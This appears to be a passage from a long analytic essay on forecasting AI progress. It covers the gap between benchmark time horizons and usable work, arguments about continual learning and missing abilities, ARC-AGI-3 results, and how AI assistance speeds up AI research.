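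If the tasks with a 46% success rate in OpenAI's records are treated as three hours long, a constant failure rate implies an 80% horizon of about 50 minutes, four times Naam's 12 minutes. It also implies a 21% success rate on six-hour tasks (0.46 squared). The actual rate was 35%, so success in OpenAI's records falls more slowly with task length than a constant failure rate predicts.

METR's data turned out to have the same pattern. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had added a second number, k, to the model:

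p = 0.5^((t / h)^k)

The failure rate is constant when k is 1, but when k is below 1 it is highest at the start of a task and then declines. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model and clustered around 0.6. The estimate for people was about 0.37, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

A low k shortens the horizons at high reliability. With k at 0.6, a success rate of 46% at three hours gives an 80% horizon of about 23 minutes. The two OpenAI figures imply an even lower k, about 0.44, and an 80% horizon of 10 minutes. METR's logistic curve, drawn through the same two figures, gives 17 minutes. Naam's 12 minutes falls within this range, so it is a reasonable reading of the records and doesn't depend on an unusual method.

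### Easy work and hard work in one average

Ord points out that mixing tasks of different difficulty can produce a declining failure rate even if agents don't become more careful as they work. Agents fail the hard tasks quickly, so the long tasks they complete are mostly easy ones.

Suppose half of a company's requests are easy and half are hard, and each kind has its own constant failure rate. An AI system succeeds on 83% of the easy three-hour tasks and 9% of the hard ones. Its overall success rate is then 46% at three hours and 35% at six, the same rates as at OpenAI. The 80% horizon is 3.6 hours for the easy work and 17 minutes for the hard work. The combined horizon is 34 minutes, which describes neither kind of work well.

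Such a wide spread is realistic, because OpenAI's agents were much better at monitoring training runs than at writing code for running models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) draws the same contrast. A manager deciding what to delegate would learn more from separate success rates for these jobs than from any average time horizon.

Mixing two kinds of work lowers the estimate from about 50 minutes to 34, which is still well above 12. To lower it to 12, the records would have to include some work that agents fail almost regardless of its length.

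### Requests that nobody could complete

In an addendum, Naam considers three objections. One is that some of the tasks may be impossible. A researcher can ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to speed up a program that is already as fast as it can be. METR, by contrast, tries to write tasks that people can do.

Impossible requests can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. Suppose 17% of requests are impossible, and agents fail at a constant rate on the others. With the same 46% success at three hours, the 80% horizon would be 11 minutes, close to Naam's figure. On the possible requests alone, it would be 68 minutes. If 20% of requests were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon, however good the agents were. These shares are invented, and this simple model doesn't reproduce the 35% success at six hours. But it shows that a fairly small share of impossible requests could account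 for much of the gap between 50 minutes and 12.

People don't reach 80% on everything either. According to Ord, the people who attempted METR's tasks succeeded only about half the time on tasks of around an hour and a half. In METR's study of software maintainers, reviewers accepted 68% of the human-written changes, so at an 80% standard even the people who wrote them would have had no time horizon. Naam's figure therefore doesn't mean agents can do only what a person does in 12 minutes. A fair comparison would need the success rate of skilled people on the same requests, judged in the same way.

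This objection is still a reason to think that the true gap is smaller than 33-fold, but it doesn't remove the gap. The same maintainers rejected about half of the agents' test-passing changes, and people had solved all of the problems those changes addressed.

The gap is also smaller at a 50% success rate than at 80%. Both curves through OpenAI's October figures give a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 20 minutes. METR's figure of 27 hours is about 12 times as long, assuming OpenAI's staff were using models about as good as the best public ones. The 50% figure from OpenAI's data is more trustworthy because it is close to the task lengths OpenAI measured, whereas the 80% figure requires extending the curve to tasks of a few minutes.

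### Errors in the benchmark horizon

Another objection in Naam's addendum is that the Epoch index might not be the best measure. Converting the index to hours is uncertain, especially for the newest models, and METR's direct measurements are uncertain too. Even Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take its estimate for Opus 4.6 literally.

The lower end of that estimate's interval was a little under half the central figure. If the benchmark horizon were overstated by the same factor, a 33-fold gap would shrink to about 15-fold. So the objection casts much more doubt on the size of the gap than on its existence.

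METR and OpenAI may also define an hour of human work differently. METR's times come from people who are new to the project. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code and works three times as fast, a three-hour job by METR's measure would be a one-hour job by OpenAI's, which alone would explain a threefold difference between their figures.

Other evidence suggests the gap is real. *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, an essay in the newsletter Gradient Updates, asks why people still do so many tasks that take ten minutes or an hour when models have longer horizons than that. Most emails take less than an hour to write, but billions of people still write them. The essay's main answer is that METR's horizons are specific to the kinds of work METR tests, and it is unclear how far they apply to other work.

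Companies may also train for the tests. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original test relied on only 14 tasks of about 1.5 to 3.5 hours, and that descriptions of such tasks were public. Most were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning engineering, which AI companies want their models to do well anyway. A developer could improve its model's horizon by buying or generating more training examples of those kinds. If this training improved the tested skills and little else, it would widen the gap over time. This could explain Naam's second claim, though the post doesn't show that any company set out to raise its METR score.

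### Whether Anthropic is an exception

Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, because the company hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. So Anthropic may be far ahead of its rivals, in which case their data would understate what the best AI can do.

A lead by Anthropic over OpenAI can't explain the 33-fold gap, because that figure compares OpenAI's records with the benchmark horizon of OpenAI's own models. It could explain part of the 133-fold figure, which uses the best models from any company. Anthropic's agents might also be better at messy work than their test scores suggest, but outsiders have little evidence about this. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers.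 Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure which was right.

METR published its main conclusion, that capabilities are advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI) summarises the report and describes Anthropic's doubled pace as progress on the Epoch index. That index is made of benchmarks, so faster progress on it is no evidence that usable work is improving as quickly. Naam calls Anthropic's secrecy irresponsible, and his complaint is fair to the extent that the missing records could show whether it is.

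### Whether the gap is growing

Constant errors cannot explain a growing gap. If a fixed share of requests is impossible, or if OpenAI's hours are always three times METR's, the internal horizon is too short by the same factor every month. Ord notes that if the failure rate falls by some factor throughout a task, the horizon at every level of reliability grows by that factor, whatever the shape of the curve. The same is true for a mixture of easy and hard work, as long as agents improve equally fast at both and the mixture stays the same.

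So a growing gap would have to come from a change in the mixture, from slower progress on hard work, or from error. Naam reports slow growth at 80% success between June and October, but four months is a short period, and the estimate of growth depends heavily on the curve. OpenAI's figures for March, 23% on the shorter group and 13% on the longer, allow a rough check over seven months:

| Horizon and curve | March | October | Growth |
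|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, METR's logistic curve | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 50%, Hamilton's curve | 37 minutes | 2 hours 19 minutes | 3.8-fold |
| 80%, METR's logistic curve | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 1.3-fold |
| 80%, Hamilton's curve | 3 minutes | 10 minutes | 3.1-fold |

METR's trend of one doubling every 3.6 months would produce 3.8-fold growth in the same seven months. The 80% horizon therefore falls far behind METR's trend on one curve and only slightly behind on the other. With just two groups of tasks at each date, both curves fit the data exactly, so the data don't favour either. Success rates on tasks of 5, 10 and 20 minutes would help far more in choosing between the curves than further debate about the formula.

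At 50% success, where the estimates depend less on the curve, they range from growth rather slower than METR's trend to growth equal to it. This is weak evidence against a fast-growing gap.

Changes in what researchers delegate can bias the measured growth of a horizon in either direction, just as they bias success rates. Suppose agents' failure rate on any given task falls to a quarter of what it was, but the typical three-hour request becomes one that a given agent is twice as likely to fail. The measured horizon only doubles, although the agents' ability has quadrupled. OpenAI could check for this bias by giving new agents a fixed sample of old requests. Until a company does this, nobody can say with confidence whether the gap is growing.

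### What a gap does to a forecast

If usable work always has a horizon r times shorter than test work, it reaches any given length later by

delay = doubling time × log2(r)

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, the delay is 18 months. The delay is 19 months for Google's 41-fold gap and 13 months for the 12-fold gap at 50% success. If progress slowed to one doubling every 7 months, the 33-fold gap would mean a delay of almost three years.

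Some large gaps stay roughly constant. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software work, but were growing at a similar rate. Someone who tried computer-use agents in 2025 would have found them very bad at jobs that take a person a few minutes. By the end of that year, models had beaten forecasters' expectations on OSWorld, which tests this skill.

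When the gap grows, the usable horizon doesn't trail the test horizon by a fixed delay. If the test horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the usable horizon every 7, the ratio between them doubles about every seven and a half months. A forecaster then has to extrapolate the usable trend instead of the test trend. The next table shows this extrapolation for an 80% horizon of 2,000 hours, starting from late 2026.

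| Present 80% horizon | Doubling time | 2,000 hours reached |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6 hours, from benchmarks | 3.6 months | 2029 |
| 12 minutes, with a constant gap | 3.6 months | 2030 |
| 12 minutes, growing as on Hamilton's curve | 4.3 months | 2031 |
| 12 minutes, growing at METR's original rate | 7 months | 2034 |
| 12 minutes, growing as on METR's logistic curve | 19 months | 2047 |

The third and last rows use the same four success rates from OpenAI, but their dates differ by 16 years. Neither is a serious forecast, since both extend seven months of uncertain data over many years. But the gap between them shows why Naam's claim about growth matters much more than his 33-fold ratio, which moves the date by only a year and a half.

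A forecaster can also count the gap twice. Some people choose a high threshold, such as a horizon of many years, because test tasks are cleaner than real ones. If they then add 18 months for Naam's gap, they correct for the same problem in both the threshold and the level. If the horizon were measured on real work, a lower threshold might be enough.

### Why usefulness can jump

Google's other results may seem hard to reconcile with an unaided horizon of 9 minutes. According to Newsroom America's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google engineers submitted over 35% more code written with agents when they used Gemini 4 Argon. Rollbacks, in which engineers undo a change they had accepted, fell by nearly a third. The Chrome browser team used the model to separate core functions from an old folder of about 6 million lines of code, and finished months of work in weeks.

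Google chose which results to announce, and they don't come from a randomised trial. They are compatible with a short horizon because engineers can divide a big job into pieces, check each piece and correct the agent when it goes wrong. An agent that rarely completes a long job alone can save a lot of time this way, but the amount of work done depends on how much people can supervise.

That limit can disappear suddenly. Suppose a consultant writes reports in ten steps that each take her an hour. Agents learn one step after another, and they do each one so well that she no longer has to check it and so fast that the time they take hardly matters.

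| Steps that agents do reliably | Her hours per report | Reports in a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 8 | 2 | 20 |
| 9 | 1 | 40 |
| 10 | 0 | No longer limited by her time |

Automating the ninth step adds 20 reports a week, more than automating the first eight added in total. Once the tenth is automated, her time no longer limits the number of reports, although the technical advance may be no bigger than the earlier ones. Someone who judged the agents just before the tenth step was automated would have been right to say that they couldn't produce a report without her.

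Reliability can have the same effect within a single step. Suppose agents succeed at 46% of three-hour jobs, their failure rate is constant over the course of a job, and that rate halves every 3.6 months. They would succeed at 82% of these jobs after 7 months, 91% after 11 months, and 99% after nearly two years. A firm that can easily check the work would benefit from the start, but one that can't check it and needs 99% reliability would get nothing for almost two years, and then could hand over the whole job. That firm would have been right that agents were useless to it until then, but its experience would have been a poor basis for predicting the following year.

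The jump isn't guaranteed, because the last step may be the hardest, as it was for self-driving cars. Ord also warns that time horizons at 99% reliability are very uncertain. Hamilton's curve makes them one-twentieth as long as METR's does, and we can't tell from the data which is right. At 3.6 months per doubling, that difference alone amounts to about 16 months of progress.

The economy as a whole may change gradually even if every job changes suddenly. The last step agents need to master differs between jobs, and they will master these steps at different times, so many separate jumps could add up to fairly smooth growth. A jump across the economy would be more likely if agents were held back in many jobs by the same missing ability, such as noticing their own mistakes or learning from a correction.

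## Arguments from what present systems cannot do

Many people who expect transformative AI to take decades point to something that AI still can't do, such as learning from experience or coping with an unfamiliar situation. Their argument usually has this form:

1. Present AI systems lack a certain ability.
2. Transformative AI needs that ability.
3. AI developers are not on a path to it.
4. So transformative AI is a long way off.

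A test of AI output can show that an ability is missing, but not that it will stay missing. A model whose successor will have the ability next year can fail the test just as badly as one whose successors will never have it. Similarly, a house under construction may have no roof, and nobody can live in it without one, but whether a family can move in by Christmas depends on whether the builder has ordered the tiles and knows how to fit them.

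The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about the path of AI development, and that claim needs its own evidence. Repeated tests that show little improvement would help, and so would a reason to think that the way developers build AI can't produce the ability.

### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) wrote in a June essay that he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his show, by tidying transcripts, choosing clips and co-writing essays. He rated their work 5 out of 10, but he was more bothered that they didn't improve with practice. A human editor notices what the audience likes and is much better after six months, whereas a model starts every session with the abilities it had at release.

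Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains why. A model's knowledge is in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its artificial neurons affect one another. Developers adjust the weights during training and freeze them before release, so an assistant that seems to remember a user is only looking up saved notes. If developers later train the model on something new, it tends to lose what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

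Patel compares this to an odd way of teaching the saxophone. A student tries to play, makes a mistake and has to leave. The next student reads notes about what went wrong, then tries to play for the first time. No student will play well, however good the notes become, because each one needs to practise. Continual learning is the ability to keep learning through practice after training.

Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist thought it would be a long time before AI could do her job. She had recently been examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. The AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that developers could easily train a model to solve it.

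Patel thinks the researcher missed the point. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist has a hundred other small tasks that change from day to day, so building a training programme for each task isn't worthwhile. An employer wants someone who can pick up all of them after a brief explanation.

Patel also argued that AI companies' spending suggested they didn't think they were close to an AI that could learn on the job. They were paying an industry of suppliers to build practice environments in which AI models learned to use a web browser or make a financial model in Excel. If an AI that could learn on the job were close, this training would soon be pointless.

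That spending is evidence about the path of AI development, not the quality of present work, but it is fairly weak evidence. If a practice environment costs a million dollars and brings in two million within a year, a company should buy it even if the company is certain that a better kind of AI will make the environment worthless the year after. The spending is therefore much better evidence of what companies needed to sell their next model than of what they expected in five years. Patel also considers the reply that it is cheaper to teach common skills once, during training, than again for every customer. He accepts this for browsers and other standard tools but thinks that most jobs depend heavily on knowledge specific to one company.

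In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, including chasing people for missing invoices. He gave the same odds that by 2032 it could learn any kind of white-collar work on the job as easily as a person. He called himself bearish about the next few years and especially bullish about the next few decades.

Both attitudes come from Patel's view of learning on the job. Today's models make disappointing employees because they can't do it, but the ability would make later models extraordinarily powerful. A person who learns a job can't hand the skill to a colleague, whereas copies of an AI could pool what they learned, so that one AI would in effect learn every job in the economy. Patel thought such a system might quickly become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people, even without better algorithms.

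### Replies to Patel

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, replied in his newsletter Interconnects that AI doesn't have to learn as people do, just as an airliner doesn't have to fly like a bird. He thinks Patel's problem is one of giving models the right information. Few people have collected everything relevant to their job in a form that a model can read. By one estimate, everything Lambert had published in the newsletter came to about 500,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, and would fit into a single session with an existing model. He expected much better tools for giving models such information in 2026 and, by 2027, models that seemed to adapt quickly to a user.

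Lambert replied by disputing the claim about the path, since companies were already working on longer memories and better retrieval. He admitted that he had never tried giving a model all his posts.

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also questions whether transformation needs continual learning. He thinks that even if models had stopped improving in 2025, people would have changed how they work to make use of them, and the effect would have been transformational. He suggests fixes for some of Patel's complaints. For example, Patel had found that a coding agent would undo an improvement they had made together because its summary of the session left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz would put the reason in a code comment, where the agent would see it next time, although he hadn't checked that this worked.

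He also points out how much people invest in training each other. A doctor in America needs four years of medical school and four of residency after college, and many employees cost their employers more than they bring in for years. Companies have invested far less in teaching a model one particular job, partly because a better model will be out in a few months. This may explain some of the difference between a model and an experienced employee. Mowshowitz was inclined to bet that AI would reach both of Patel's milestones sooner than Patel thought.

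The saxophone example supports Patel's argument because nobody can put the skill into words. Much office knowledge, such as which clients pay late, is easier to write down. The replies are strongest for jobs that consist of knowledge that is easy to write down, and weakest for work like video editing, where an editor's sense of pace comes from years of watching what works.

Greenblatt, commenting on Patel's first essay, thought the gap was a matter of degree. People learn at work mostly by noticing when something has gone well or badly and adjusting, and developers could train a model on the same signals. Models are worse at judging their own work and need far more examples, but they are improving at both. He thought a training loop run by the AI itself could probably handle Patel's podcasting tasks. If so, building a separate training programme for each laboratory's slides might no longer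 be absurdly expensive.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, agreed with Patel about what models lacked in 2025 and seriously disagreed only about how soon they would gain it. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job by the end of 2028, instead of Patel's 2032, because he expected AI that could write code better than any person to speed up the research.

Researchers are trying to give models the ability to learn continually. The publication Transformer describes Nested Learning, a Google method in which some of a model's weights change quickly while others stay stable to protect older knowledge. Google's model built with this method had at most 1.3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought the method probably just made models forget a little less. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying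 solution to continual learning in 2026. In August 2026, Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, still treated it as a future development and still doubted that AI could do whole jobs by passing notes from one session to the next.

### How Patel changed his forecast

Three months later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year he would probably have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and considers 2027 plausible.

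Patel's opinion of present models had hardly changed. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says that they are still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor.

In December 2025 he found it very implausible that an AI without a child's ability to learn could invent the algorithm for AGI. He changed his mind mainly because AI's results in mathematics persuaded him that models can make important discoveries on well-defined problems despite their other weaknesses. He thinks much of AI research consists of such problems. If automated research can produce a child's ability to learn, models don't need to have it first.

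So one person moved his forecast by years while his view of AI's weaknesses barely changed, though that doesn't make the new forecast right. Lambert had thought Patel too gloomy about continual learning, but is now the more sceptical of the two. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) agrees that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run huge numbers of chips. He thinks this will make experiments much easier but won't make the models very different in nature.

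Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, gives a current version of the argument from missing abilities. Forecasters often assume that an AI that excels at AI research will soon excel at everything else. Many people with long timelines think this step needs data from outside AI research, which may be slow to collect. Tadepalli finds it plausible that tasks without clear measures of success will slow progress, but he is undecided. He points out that METR's report on Anthropic covers only the automation of AI research, so its findings needn't persuade anyone who doubts that other abilities will soon follow.

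### Missing ability or slow adoption

Outside programming, AI had not brought most companies much value by late 2025. Patel took this as evidence that the models lacked necessary abilities. He called the usual explanation, that new technologies take a long time to spread, "cope". Following the researcher Steven Byrnes, he noted that skilled immigrants start contributing to an economy almost at once. He argued that an AI with human abilities should be even easier to bring in, because it could read all of a company's messages in minutes, and an employer could copy an AI worker that had already done well instead of risking a bad hire.

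The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue the opposing view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing products that use it, and changing how people work, which takes time. Electric motors did little for factories until owners rebuilt the factories around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals and regulators need to learn how a tool fails before they rely on it.

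The two views lead to different predictions:

| Question | Patel's 2025 view | "Normal technology" view |
|---|---|---|
| What if models stopped improving? | Office work would stay much as it is | Use would keep growing for years as firms reorganised |
| What if AI could learn on the job? | Firms would take it on faster than they hire people | Firms would still need years to change their work and rules |
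| Where does AI spread first? | Where it has the abilities the job needs | Where mistakes are cheap and firms can easily change how they work |

Both sides can explain why AI has spread fastest in programming. Models are unusually good at it, but programmers can also adopt a tool without asking many people, and tests catch some of the tool's mistakes. Researchers could learn more from fields where models do well in realistic trials but workers rarely use them. If use stays low for years after the models are good enough, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

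Patel prefers to judge AI systems by their revenue. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he argued that companies would spend trillions on AI that could do the same work. By July 2026, as Todd records, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning at a rate of $100 billion a year. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion, that is a third of 1%, so the models are clearly far from replacing them. But in December 2025 Patel had guessed that AI would be earning hundreds of billions by 2030, and revenue is on course to reach that much sooner. Revenue, like a test score, measures what AI can do now, and it can be low while rising very quickly.

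AI adoption may be slow because present systems lack certain abilities. An AI that learned like a new employee could take on a job without changes to how the job is done. If an AI can't learn, employers have to reorganize the job around it, with people writing down what everyone knows and checking the output, and that takes years. So the "normal technology" view may describe the present AI market well but be a poor guide to what happens once AI can learn on the job.

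In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. Someone can agree that AI will eventually do most intellectual work but doubt that it will transform the world soon after it can do that work.

### The first-step fallacy

Optimists can make a similar mistake when they see AI gain some ability, call it a step towards transformative AI, and conclude that more such steps will get there. Someone who climbs a hill also gets closer to the sky with each step, but will never reach it by climbing. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), credits the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with naming this error the first-step fallacy.

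Dreyfus had in mind the AI programs of the 1960s and 1970s, which followed rules that people had written. Some did well in tiny artificial worlds, such as a table of toy blocks. Researchers expected to extend them to the real world, but the programs lacked common sense, and adding more rules didn't fix that.

This is the argument from missing abilities in reverse. Optimists conclude from a success that current methods will lead to transformative AI, just as pessimists conclude from a failure that they won't. Neither a success nor a failure is enough to show whether they will.

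The best reply to Dreyfus is that current forecasts rest on years of measurements rather than a first step, and that the same general approach has repeatedly gone past points where critics expected it to stop. This record doesn't prove that the approach will eventually succeed, but it can be evidence that success is more likely, and it gives good reason to distrust the next critic who predicts a limit.

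That reply works only for forecasts about the same path. Patel complains that people use the prestige of one trend to support claims about another. As developers trained models on more text with more computing power, the models' errors fell smoothly and predictably. There was no comparable public trend for reinforcement learning. He cites Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning would need about a million times more computing power to produce a gain as large as that from one GPT generation to the next.

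Dreyfus was right that hand-written rules would not produce common sense, but researchers eventually made great progress on the problem by training large networks on huge amounts of text. Even a sound argument that the current method will fail does not establish how soon somebody will find one that works.

### ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games, to test an ability that critics thought AI lacked. Players get no rules and no stated goal, so they have to explore, work out how the game behaves and remember what they learn (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every game and the best AI models scored under 1%.

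A pessimist could have argued that models can't make sense of unfamiliar situations, that a useful worker must, and that nothing in current methods would fix this. The scores since then are:

| Model | Date | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models at launch | March 2026 | Under 1% | Not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

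The September figure of 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November figures come from Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), which quotes ARC Prize.

The two setups differ in the harness, the program that shows the game to the model and passes on its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how OpenAI found in July that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much better with two settings that helped it remember more. One kept the model's earlier reasoning, and the other condensed a long history to fit into the session. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the standard harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with the new settings.

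So part of the apparent inability came from a poor memory setup. This gives some support to Lambert's view that memory is largely a matter of engineering, at least for tasks as short as a game. But none of this changed the model's weights, and a game is much shorter than six months in an editing job.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness for GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result. The harness explains the 37 points between the model's two scores, but not the rise from under 1% to 62.7% on the standard setup. Anyone who had said in March that this ability was many years away would have been badly wrong within six months.

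It is less clear how much else the games measure. Faisal reports that a small team won the ARC-AGI-3 section of the foundation's 2026 competition with a score of 72.56%, using software that anyone can run offline. A system can therefore do well at these games without being anything close to a general worker.

Mowshowitz (2026), a heavy user, judges in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra, the most successful model, has the intelligence but became worse in many of the ways that make a model useful. He mostly uses a Claude model instead. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all the engineering but lacked the judgement for open-ended research. Since at least June 2025, Patel has been waiting for AI systems that learn on the job.

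These gaps may have lasted because developers can't easily score an ability such as "notice what this audience enjoys". ARC-AGI-3 is therefore a strong warning against assuming that AI systems will continue to lack an ability that a program can test, but a much weaker warning against assuming the same about messy tasks.

### Moving the goalposts

When AI passes a test, critics often name another ability as the real obstacle. People who expect rapid progress call this moving the goalposts. Patel thinks the complaint is often fair, but that moving the goalposts is sometimes justified. If someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 model in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. By late 2025 the model existed but had not automated that much work. He concluded that jobs require more than he had realised.

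That is a reasonable way to learn from a mistake. A test is a stand-in for what people care about, and if models pass it without the expected effect on the economy, it was a poor stand-in. Some obstacles also stay hidden until others are removed. *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of electricity, whose importance to data centres few people saw until companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in them.

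But a success can also show that progress is fast, and a critic who changes the requirements afterward should take account of that. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI lacks five abilities and expects each to take four years, one after another, so she puts transformative AI 20 years away. The first ability arrives after one year, but she then discovers another she had overlooked, so five remain. If she still says 20 years, she has corrected her list but ignored her mistake about speed. If the remaining abilities also took one year each, they would take only five years in total. One success doesn't justify assuming that, but she should lower her estimate somewhat unless she has a reason to think the first ability was unusually easy.

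Critics are being evasive when they change the goal but never their forecast date, or when they won't name any result that would count. Patel's prediction that each success would reveal another missing "X, Y, and Z thing" came close to this, because it was compatible with almost any outcome short of full automation. But he had also given dates for particular abilities, and he changed his forecast when AI did better at mathematics than he had expected.

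In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, written the day Astra's result came out, Marcus (2026) calls the result impressive but not proof of AGI. He expects the model to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. This prediction is useful because he made it before people had used the model much. It would be more useful if he had specified a task and a failure rate, since every model has some problems.

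Companies can also shift to standards that are easier to meet. OpenAI defines AGI by economically valuable work, but its announcement of GPT-6 Astra highlighted the model's 99.9% score on puzzle games. An October 2026 EconoTimes article on Astra's two scores notes that OpenAI published no result for the model on GDPval, the company's own test of professional tasks, so the scores do not show whether Astra meets the definition.

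Patel's bet about taxes is a better test than most. He specified the whole job, including the receipts and the emails, set the standard at what a competent manager could do in a week, and gave the year as 2028. Even if a developer trained a model specifically to pass the test, that model would be able to do people's taxes.

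## When present systems speed up AI research

In the savings example, Anna's balance had no effect on how much she put aside each month. Suppose her account now pays generous interest. A larger balance grows faster, so a mistake about today's balance also leads to a mistake about how fast it will grow. AI research is similar because AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors, and how well they do it affects how soon those successors arrive.

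*When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes two reactions to present systems speeding up AI research. Some observers take it as a sign that fully automated AI research is on its way, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software.

AI help can make progress accelerate only if it grows faster than the difficulty of the research. Suppose a new generation of models takes 12 months to build, and each generation makes research 50% faster. The next generation takes 8 months, the one after that takes a little over 5, and the total never exceeds 36 months, however many generations follow. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. If each generation also needs 50% more research than the last, every generation takes 12 months and progress doesn't accelerate. If each needs twice as much research as the last, the time per generation grows to 16 months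 and then 21.

### What a partial speed-up is worth

If AI makes a share f of the work go s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the speed-up of the whole job is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

When half of the work goes ten times faster, the whole job goes only 1.8 times faster. Other combinations give:

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 3 times faster | 10 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
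| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 2.7 | 6.9 | 20 |

The value of s depends on the quality of AI work because it has to account for the time people spend checking and repairing that work. Suppose an agent writes code in a tenth of the time a person needs, but a researcher then spends three tenths of the original time finding and fixing its mistakes. Coding is then 2.5 times faster instead of ten times faster. If coding is half of the job, the whole job goes 1.4 times faster.

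The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions, but they do more of whatever becomes easier. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the true gain. He estimates that if researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding, their output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This exceeds the table's ceiling of 2 because his formula lets extra code partly make up for other work. For example, a researcher who can produce code quickly can try two ideas instead of thinking hard about which is better.

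Kwa's estimate depends much more on the value of the code than on how well code can replace other work, which hardly affects it. In METR's early-2025 trial, programmers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If AI inflates the number of lines in Anthropic's code to the same degree, and speeds up unimportant code the most, the estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Some of the new code may also be barely useful. For example, Kwa's colleagues have used AI to redo a project's entire statistical method for one quick check. His central estimate is about 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree.

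### Why faster researchers are not enough

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and AI that helps them think and code faster doesn't give them more chips. Kwa uses a rough formula from Greenblatt:

research speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a demanding definition of labour speed-up. A fourfold speed-up means that a company would be as happy with its AI as it would be without any AI if its technical staff did everything, including meetings, four times as fast.

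With the same number of chips, researchers who work 1.7 times faster raise the pace of progress only 1.3-fold. Raising the pace 1.7-fold takes 2.6 times the labour, and doubling it takes 3.5 times. These figures depend heavily on exponents that are guesses. If the exponent on labour were 0.4, doubling the pace would take 5.7 times the labour, and if it were 0.7, it would take 2.7 times.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arrives at a higher figure. Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better algorithms. If each had supplied half of past progress, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace on their own. Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3 because the real acceleration is uncertain. If labour and experiments matter equally for finding algorithms,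 labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. She raises this to perhaps 10 because several months of faster research have already used up some of the easier discoveries.

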